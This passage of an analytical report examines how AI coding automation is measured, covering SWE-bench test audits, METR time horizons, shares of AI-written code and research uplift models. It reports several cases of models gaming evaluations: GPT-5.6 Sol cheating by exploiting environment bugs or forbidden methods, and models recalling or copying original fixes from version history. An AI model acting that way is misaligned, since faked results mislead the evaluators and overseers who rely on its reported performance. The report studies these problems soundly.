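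For these results, the models had one attempt at each patch, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the work. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The gap still matters for measuring how much work AI has taken over, because a person has to write the comments and read the next version.

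The choice of grader also changes the time horizon. METR calculated one for each model from the SWE-bench time estimates:

| Model | 50% horizon according to the tests | 50% horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

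GPT-5's horizon is about ten times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's when tests determine success, but the two are equal when maintainers decide. The individual figures are unreliable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. METR is confident only that horizons are much longer when based on tests than on maintainers' decisions, and not that progress is slower by the maintainers' standard.

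The study assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. METR checked this by having maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and they found that valid work had failed the tests on only one issue. OpenAI's audits suggest that good work fails tests more often than this.

### Auditing the tests

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of at least 59.4%, or about 82 problems:

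| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests try to load a function with a specific name that the description never gives. A system can fix the fault correctly and still fail because it chose another name. In another problem, the original programmer fixed three faults at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

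The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, and doesn't show how common faults are in the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose these problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and problems with faulty tests are especially likely to end up in such a group. The 82 faulty problems it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The 362 unaudited problems may have faults too. Because o3 regularly solved them, their tests can't be rejecting every correct solution, but they could still be accepting incorrect ones, which an audit of failures would not detect.

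METR's one issue in 27 is lower than 16.4%, but the two figures are compatible. OpenAI's reviewers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers checked whether the tests had rejected a particular good patch. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong. METR's sample was also small and not random. Even in a random sample of 27, one case would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%.

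OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems before. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required an option that the description left out, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the published notes for a later version of the software. Unfair tests therefore give an advantage to a model that has seen the original fix, because it knows the unstated details.

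OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew this recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This is a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, but it leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

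Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass because their tests let incomplete fixes through. Engineers chose this fault most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1% in their review.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score between 66% and 73%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. It may have guessed what the tests checked for, remembered the original fix or benefited from weak tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

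Even with perfect tests, a completion rate would depend on the model's set-up as well as the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch AI upgraded the software around the models and the limits on how much text they could process. Anyone comparing two completion rates should therefore check that the models had the same set-up.

### Scoring attempts that break the rules

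METR considers an attempt cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method the task forbids. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious attempts, and staff look for others by hand. Several people check the flagged attempts before METR changes any scores. By default, it counts cheating as failure.

In June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

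| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. No task in METR's suite takes a person longer than 30 hours, so both higher figures are extrapolations far beyond the data.

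The rule for scoring cheating can strongly affect the measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (4 out of 7) if METR leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Because the horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, counting cheating as failure puts it below the length of these tasks, while the other two rules put it above. If these are the longest tasks in the suite, the data set no upper limit on the horizon under those two rules.

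Counting cheating as failure makes sense for estimating how much useful work a model would deliver, since a faked result is useless. It may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Excluding the attempts is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, excluding these attempts removes mostly failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. The exclusion also left METR without any data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. Counting cheating as success measures how well a model can satisfy the grader by any means.

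Undetected cheating counts as success under all of these rules. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so changing a few sentences could change the model's time horizon.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

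### Messy tasks

Test tasks are usually tidier than real work. Lee observes that goals at work can change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

To measure how far its tasks resemble such work, METR rated them for "messiness". Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that they expected to be more common in real work and to make tasks harder for AI, and gave each task one point for every property it had. For example, a task gets a point if:

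- the worker could easily make a mistake that cannot be undone;
- the situation changes even when the worker does nothing;
- the worker has no ready way to check an answer before submitting it;
- the work involves coordinating with others in real time.

The tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, which would make it messier than any task in the suite.

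Messier tasks also tend to take people longer, so Kwa and colleagues compared each task's success rate with the rate its length would predict. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after accounting for length.

If this relationship continued beyond the suite, the success rate on a task with a score of 9 would be 47 percentage points lower than on an average task of the same length. A model that completed half of the average tasks would complete about 3% of these. But there are no data for such tasks, and the relationship can't stay linear for long because success rates can't fall below zero.

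Kwa and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the ratings. They chose properties that they thought made tasks difficult for the models of the time, which could exaggerate the importance of messiness and make the ratings less useful for later models. The properties also don't always make a task harder for AI. In METR's experiment with meaningless file names, described earlier, o1 did better on the messier version.

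Messiness seems to have affected AI's success rates more than its progress. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite. This is evidence against the view that AI was improving only on tidy tasks. However, even the messier half was fairly tidy, and a program graded every task in it.

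### Adding up tasks of different sizes

A completion rate normally counts every task equally. Suppose a team has ten tasks that would each take a person 15 minutes and one that would take 40 hours, making 42.5 hours in total. One AI system completes all the short tasks, and another completes only the long one:

| | Completes the ten short tasks | Completes the long task |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 91% | 9% |
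| Share of the human time | 6% | 94% |

The team could truthfully report that the first system completes 91% of its tasks, even though a person would still have to do 40 of the 42.5 hours of work.

SWE-bench Verified has a milder form of this problem. Annotators estimated that 455 of its 500 tasks would take less than an hour. Kwa and colleagues convert the annotators' time bands into single figures (3.9 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours and 8 hours). On those figures, the benchmark represents about 250 hours of work, and the 45 longest tasks account for 43% of it. A system that solved all 455 shorter tasks and no others would score 91% but do only 57% of the work by time.

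Weighting by human time can let a few long tasks dominate the result, and their times are the least certain. If the 40-hour task really takes 10 hours, the ten short tasks make up 20% of the work instead of 6%. An error of this size is quite possible when nobody has timed the task. It is therefore better to report the completion rate separately for each range of task lengths, along with the number of tasks in each. METR's curve also relates success to task length instead of averaging over all the tasks.

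### Succeeding half the time

The 50% in a time horizon is a convenient point for measurement, because it is where a limited number of tasks gives the most precise estimate. It isn't a standard that most users would accept. Many jobs consist of several steps that all have to be right, and the chance of completing the whole job falls quickly with the number of steps. For ten independent steps, the figures are:

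| Success rate for each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Mistakes do less damage in real projects than this implies, because people and AI systems can notice them and go back to fix them. But they need something to reveal the mistake, and the METR reviews show that work that passes its tests can still have many problems.

Retrying a failed task also helps less than one might expect from a 50% success rate. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. But GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, and always passed or always failed the rest. If each task with mixed results had a 50% chance per attempt, four attempts would raise the share of tasks solved from 50% to only about 65%. Someone would also have to recognise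 the successful attempt, because a team that retries until the tests pass will sometimes accept a bad patch.

People don't always meet a high standard on these tasks either. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for their human baseliners, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure too low because many baseliners gave up for reasons such as the payment scheme. Still, comparing a model's 50% horizon with a person who always succeeds would understate how well the model does relative to people.

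How reliable an AI system has to be depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone can detect it. A 50% success rate may be good enough for drawing a chart, which a researcher can check at a glance and redraw if it is wrong. An agent that manages a training run overnight may need to succeed far more than 99% of the time, because one unnoticed mistake could waste days of computing. Very few of METR's tasks are ones where a single mistake has such serious consequences.

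## What do counts of AI-written and merged code show?

Companies rarely write hidden tests for their engineers' everyday work, so their closest equivalent to a completed task is a merged change. When AI companies report how much of their engineering is automated, they usually give the share of merged code that AI wrote. They calculate this share by dividing the lines they attribute to AI by all the lines they count, and they have to define both.

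### Attributing code to AI

There are several ways to tell whether AI wrote a piece of code, and each makes different mistakes:

| Evidence | What counts as AI-written | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Log of accepted suggestions | Text that the programmer accepted in the code editor | Includes text that the programmer later rewrote, and misses code copied from a chatbot |
| Agent's account or branch name | Everything in a pull request that an agent opened | Includes a person's later edits, and misses agents that work under a person's account |
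| Co-author tag in the commit message | The whole commit | Programmers can turn the tag off |
| Label on the pull request | The whole pull request | Depends on who applies the label, and when |
| Classifier trained on examples | Code that resembles AI output | Makes errors in both directions |

Suppose an agent writes a 100-line function and a programmer rewrites 40 of the lines before merging it. The merged function contains 60 lines written by the agent, but a co-author tag would attribute all 100 to the agent.

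Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used several of these clues to find people who use AI tools on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. Pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent come from branches whose names begin with "codex/", and GitHub's own agent has its own account. Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer and is harder to spot, so they looked for people who had added a CLAUDE.md instruction file to a public project. When they compared public traces with GitHub's internal records for November 2025, the traces identified only 24% of the people using autonomous agents but covered 73% of their use.

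Classifiers can find AI-written code that nobody has tagged. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that applied one to over 30 million Python contributions. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of new functions with AI support.

### Choosing the denominator

Take an invented team that produces 35,000 lines in a month:

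| Kind of code | AI | People | Other automatic tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged into the product | 6,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Scripts and experiments, never merged | 18,000 | 2,000 | – |

AI wrote 40% of the merged lines (6,000 of 15,000). If the team leaves out lines from other automatic tools, the share rises to 60%. If it also counts the scripts and experiments, the share rises to 80% (24,000 of 30,000). All three figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a press release as "the share of our code written by AI".

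Published figures can differ even more. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), Claude Code produces 2.6 million commits a week on GitHub, or 4.5% of all public commits, which implies about 58 million public commits a week. The same article gives GitHub's total as 275 million commits a week, presumably including private projects. Claude Code's 2.6 million public commits are less than 1% of that total.

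### Google's and Anthropic's figures

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2026, Google put the share at 75%. "New code" may or may not include scripts and automatically generated files.

Anthropic uses a more specific measure, the share of lines merged into its codebase that Claude wrote. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says this share was more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly claimed 90% or more, but their figure included scripts and experimental code. The company also considers its 80% figure conservative because it cannot trace all of Claude's lines and because the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote.

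Google reported a share of over 25% in October 2024, when Anthropic's was apparently still in the low single digits. Anthropic makes AI coding models, so it seems unlikely that it used them so much less than Google did. More likely, the two companies recorded different things. Anthropic says its staff in those years used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their editors, and copied code usually leaves no trace of where it came from. If Anthropic's count missed this code, part of the increase in its share came from AI-written code becoming easier to trace.

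Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged the 90% claim in 2025 by the code committed to relevant repositories. It guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of that code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code with little effort. One reader objected that this would mean the quality of Anthropic's committed code had fallen a long way. The reader argued that developers are responsible for what goes into their pull requests, and that a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising.

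If people still write as many lines as before and AI adds the rest, a share s of AI-written code means that total output has grown by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). A share of 80% would then mean five times as much code, and 90% would mean ten times as much. But if AI only replaces lines that people would have written, the total doesn't change. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the total as well as the share.

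In one article, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The article's opening instead gives the base period as 2021–2025. Lines per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025, so including 2025 would raise the base and reduce the multiple. For example, if output in 2025 was double the earlier level, an eightfold increase over 2024 would be a 6.7-fold increase over the five-year average. The comparison with 2024 is more precise and better to quote.

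If output per engineer is eight times the 2024 level and just over 80% of it comes from Claude, the remaining lines amount to almost 1.6 times an engineer's total output in 2024. Claude's high share therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's engineers are typing less code than before. They may not be typing more, though, because the remainder includes generated code and lines by Claude that the company failed to trace. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

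### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses, using records of both its AI use and its output. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

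How much output rose depends on what one counts and compares:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per engineer, including months with none | 2.31 times |
| Pull requests authored per active developer | 2.09 times |
| Same developer before and after AI, adjusted for the date of the mandate | 1.72 times |
| Same developer before and after AI, compared with colleagues in the same month | 1.46 times |

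The widely quoted "doubling" is the second row, which counts all the pull requests developers opened, including those never merged. That number rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month between early 2025 and April 2026. The company set its target for merged pull requests, which rose slightly more.

Neither of these figures isolates the effect of AI, since other things at the company changed during the same year. Comparing AI users with non-users would also be misleading, because the early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues before they had the tools. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI,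 and the rest of the gain built up with continued use.

Estimates of the average effect over the whole period after adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and some of the lower ones were not clearly different from zero. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Someone with a busy month ahead may use AI more and also open more pull requests, which would make the tools look more effective than they are.

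This is the best available evidence on the dispute over the 90% claim, and it favours Redwood Research's guess over the reader's. AI contributed to about 90% of the pull requests, but output per developer had at most roughly doubled. The comparison is loose because the label applies to whole pull requests and the data come from a company other than Anthropic. Pull requests had also become larger, so the increase is bigger when measured in lines. At April's level of AI use, the model for lines implies 2.25 times as many lines per developer, while the equivalent model for pull requests implies 1.77 times as many pull requests.

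Staff do not seem to have responded to the public target by splitting their work into more pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 and the proportion with ten lines or fewer fell. Bug fixes and new features increased more than routine maintenance. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that staff were simply gaming the target, though He and colleagues point out that none of them measures what the extra code was worth.

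The company also lost some human review, which the target did not measure. Its total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing. Merged changes were no more likely to be reversed than before, but reversals are a crude measure of quality. They miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain in two years.

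Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. Claude Code spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, and gains in its older repositories were small and statistically uncertain. For these reasons, He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

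### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured output at stages closer to the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, before most of these tools existed. They compared the two over the 30 weeks after adoption. The table gives the average change in weeks 21 to 30 for three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

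| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

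The same tools appear to have multiplied output by 17 or by 1.3, depending on the row. Press reports usually compare the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases, but only the commits figure covers autonomous agents. Demirer and colleagues did not estimate releases for these agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. Without the agents, commits rose by about 145%, still nearly five times the rise in releases.

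The combined column also adds up results from different people. The autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, and nobody measured one group of developers adopting all three. The averages also count every developer equally, however little they produce. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had made fewer than one commit every two weeks, but by 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting the four groups by their earlier commits gives an increase of about 70% instead of 109%.

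People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. A bias of this size would explain little of the 109% increase for interactive agents, but a similar bias could account for much of the 20% increase in releases. Releases are also rare, so the 20% estimate comes from the minority of developers who had published at least one shortly before adopting the tool.

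To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work such as reviewing and testing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how well more code can make up for a lack of human work. When σ is below one, human work sets a ceiling. In the standard two-input version of such a model, an unlimited supply of code raises a stage's output by a factor of at most

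(1 − s)^(−σ / (1 − σ)),

where s is code's initial share of the stage's costs. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25. If code accounts for half of the costs, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so even free and unlimited code would raise output by only 26% unless people also did more at that stage. They chose the value of σ that best fits the shrinking gains, so it describes the pattern but isn't independent evidence that people are the bottleneck.

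Another possible explanation is that each release contains more improvements. A team could keep publishing a new version every month but put three times as many improvements into each one. The number of releases would then understate the gain, while the number of lines overstates it.

App store data are useful here because they include customers' behaviour. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly figures from Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

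Either many of the additional apps are poor or people need longer to discover good ones, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves rather than for app stores. This includes internal tools that can save a research team hours every week and nearly all the code for training AI models.

### Output and attention at Anthropic

Anthropic published figures on internal work in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which combined its employment and AI-use records with surveys and interviews. Between December 2025 and May 2026, commits per engineer rose 5.1-fold, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Contracts processed per legal employee rose 3.1-fold, deals closed per salesperson 1.7-fold, and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold.

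The smaller increases in closed deals and new hires may be more informative than the larger increase in commits, because a company wants deals and employees for their own sake, while a commit is a step towards something else. But deals also depend on demand, so a fast-growing company may close more of them per salesperson without help from AI.

Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. Output rose sharply after adoption. As in the other studies, nobody assigned the tools at random, and engineers with more ambitious projects may have had more reason to adopt them. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that code by people and code by agents did not differ on several signals of later correction or deletion. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that these signals miss some aspects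 of quality.

By August 2026, agents directed by employees ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked, and for 19 hours in the research departments. According to Diario TI, the study counts each employee as working 40 hours a week. For agents, it adds up the running time of every agent and subagent, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. Ten subagents that search the same files for an hour therefore add ten hours, whether or not they find anything. The ratio measures how much AI the staff run, and an agent hour is not equivalent to an hour of human work.

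Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* and Diario TI report that the agents spend about 80% of their time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead describes the 80% as the share of delays caused by waiting for human input. If the first description is right, someone with five open sessions would have an average of one agent working at a time.

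Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents can produce. Even outside the technical departments, employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and such supervisory work grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, although idle agents are a problem only if the work they could do is worth someone's attention.

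### Why value can grow more slowly than volume

When code becomes easier to produce, people use it for less valuable purposes. Imagine a team that has time for ten changes a month, each worth $1,000. AI then allows it to make 30. The team was already making the most valuable changes, so the next ten are worth $500 each and the last ten $200 each. The number of merged changes triples, but their total value rises by only 70%, from $10,000 to $17,000. This can happen without anyone gaming a target or writing worse code. High-quality code can still have little value, which also answers the reader's objection to Redwood Research's guess.

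Other causes inflate the count without adding any value. An agent that hasn't seen an existing function may write a second one that does the same job, and later fixes then have to go into both. Agents can also write longer code than the problem needs, which was a complaint maintainers made about AI patches in METR's review. Targets can also inflate the count if developers split their work to meet them. He and colleagues found no sign that developers had done this, and Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, but targets may have inflated other companies' counts.

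### Work that used to cost too much

In the example above, the 20 additional changes still added $7,000 of value. If each cost the team $100 in computing and supervision, they were worth making. A low average value therefore doesn't mean the extra code was wasted.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in the company's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fall in errors is evidence of the work's value, regardless of how many fixes it took. The four-year estimate is a poor guide to that value because the company had presumably decided that the problem was not worth four years of an engineer's time. The same reasoning applies to the Bun port, which nobody would have done by hand.

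*Anthropic studied its own engineers to see how AI is changing work*, an article about a survey of 132 of the company's engineers, reports that 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks they would not otherwise have done, such as nice-to-have data dashboards that were too expensive to build by hand. If this new work is worth less per hour than the rest, counting all AI-assisted work as time saved will overstate the benefit, and leaving out the new work will understate it.

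Counts of merged code miss some of the most useful code in research. A researcher might have Claude write a 300-line script to test an idea, learn within an hour that the idea doesn't work, and delete the script. Anthropic's figure for merged code excludes such scripts, even though the result may have saved the team a month.

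## How much faster does AI make the research?

A count of merged code measures neither the value of the code nor the speed of the research that uses it. People who want a figure for speed usually talk about uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's or team's speed or output. A claim of "fourfold uplift" can mean at least four things:

| Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time saved on assisted tasks | How much longer would the tasks people did with AI have taken without it? |
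| Output per person | How much more does each person produce, for example in lines or commits? |
| Labour acceleration | How much faster would everyone have to work, at everything, to make up for losing AI? |
| Speed of AI progress | How much faster do AI systems improve? |

The third meaning comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, which calls it serial labor acceleration. It is the X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having all its staff work X times as fast without AI, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Having X times as many employees would be worth much less, because ten people can't finish a chain of dependent steps ten times as fast as one person.

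The first meaning is the easiest to measure and probably the least useful. A reader of Redwood Research's post objected that it doesn't account for how AI changes which work a company does. The four meanings can differ widely, and simple arithmetic explains most of the differences.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose one kind of work takes up a share p of a researcher's time, and AI makes it k times as fast. If she keeps doing the same mix of work, Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole:

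speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

In a 40-hour week with 16 hours of coding, p is 40%. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the 16 hours shrink to two. The other 24 hours don't change, so the same work takes 26 hours and the speed-up is 40/26, or about 1.5. Even if coding were instant, the other work would still take 24 hours, so the speed-up would be about 1.7.

The researcher now has 14 hours to spare. If she spends them on the same mix of work as before, she will write only about 1.5 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as they used to. Unless most of the extra lines are padding, their mix of work has changed, and Amdahl's law alone doesn't describe their situation.

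### Shifting time towards cheap work

When coding becomes cheap, a researcher may replace some of her other work with it. Instead of thinking for a day about which of five methods will work best, she can have AI implement all five. How far this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between code and the rest of research. If she always divides her time in the most productive way, a standard economic model gives

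uplift = ((1 − p) + p × k^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1)).

With σ at zero, code can't replace anything else and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At one, it becomes k^p, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. For the researcher above, with coding at 40% of her time and eight times as fast, the results are:

| σ | Uplift | Share of time she now spends coding | Code she produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 8% | 1.5 times as much |
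| 0.5 | 1.8 | 19% | 3.8 times as much |
| 1 | 2.3 | 40% | 8 times as much |
| 2 | 3.8 | 84% | 17 times as much |

Uplift here means labour acceleration. The same coding tool gives an uplift of anywhere from 1.5 to 3.8, depending on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research. The amount of code a researcher produces depends even more strongly on σ, so it may be possible to learn something about σ from the code.

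### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's time-horizon paper, tried this in July 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much faster its staff now code, but the company had published the eightfold rise in merged lines per person. Kwa asked how much labour acceleration would produce such a rise. He made four main assumptions:

- Researchers spent about half their time coding before AI.
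- AI doesn't speed up the other half at all.
- Researchers divide their time so as to make the most research progress.
- A line of code is worth as much as it was before, apart from the normal decline in value as code becomes more plentiful.

In this model, the rise in code output equals k^σ × uplift^(1 − σ). Combining this with the earlier formula, and setting the rise to eight, gives the coding speed and the uplift for any value of σ:

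| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| Very large | 4 | 100% | 4 |

The uplift hardly changes over most of the table because researchers adjust how much time they spend coding. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they spend less time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast. That speed frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, but they can at most double it. Part of the eightfold rise then comes from longer coding hours rather than from AI.

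Kwa considers a coding speed-up above 23 implausible and therefore rules out values of σ below about 0.5. He also tried a version in which AI speeds up important code much less than unimportant code. His central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, and he thinks the uplift is probably above 2. He notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

### Objections to the estimate

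The most serious objections concern the assumption that new lines are worth as much as old ones. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers completed tasks with and without AI, and added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Kwa's central estimate from these data is 1.83. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by that factor, its useful output has risen 4.4-fold instead of eightfold, and the uplift is about 2.1 (with σ = 1). A colleague suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that half of what remains might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code as before and an uplift of 1.6.

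Kwa replies that verbosity can't explain most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and he doubts that newer models are much wordier. This is a good reply to the point about verbosity but a weaker one to the point about low value, because people attempt more marginal projects as code gets easier to produce. His model allows for some decline in value, but the actual decline may be larger than it predicts.

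Another reader questioned the assumption that researchers divide their time well. Kwa infers from the amount of code that code must be a fairly good substitute for other work. One could equally assume that code is a poor substitute and infer that people are writing more of it than is useful. The best available estimate of σ, Demirer and colleagues' figure of 0.25, gives this objection some support. That figure describes the path from code to released software, and it would require coding at Anthropic to be about 270 times as fast. Either code substitutes for other work more easily in AI research than in ordinary software, or many of Anthropic's new lines add little.

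Some of the code is for products such as Claude Code rather than for research. These products bring in customers, so improving them may be a sensible use of an engineer's time even if it doesn't make the next model arrive sooner. A programmer who uses agents at another company wrote that his team tests many more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

Kwa's argument is most useful for showing what someone must believe to hold that the uplift is below 2. With σ at one, the eightfold figure would have to overstate the growth in useful code by a factor of more than two. This is possible, but Anthropic could check it in an afternoon or so with a test one reader proposed, in which AI deletes every unnecessary line from large samples of its old and new code without changing what the programs do.

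### Limited computing power

Faster researchers don't necessarily mean faster research, because they also need computers on which to run their experiments. If the staff work four times as fast while the company has the same number of chips, experiments queue up. Redwood Research uses a simple formula for this:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour acceleration^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

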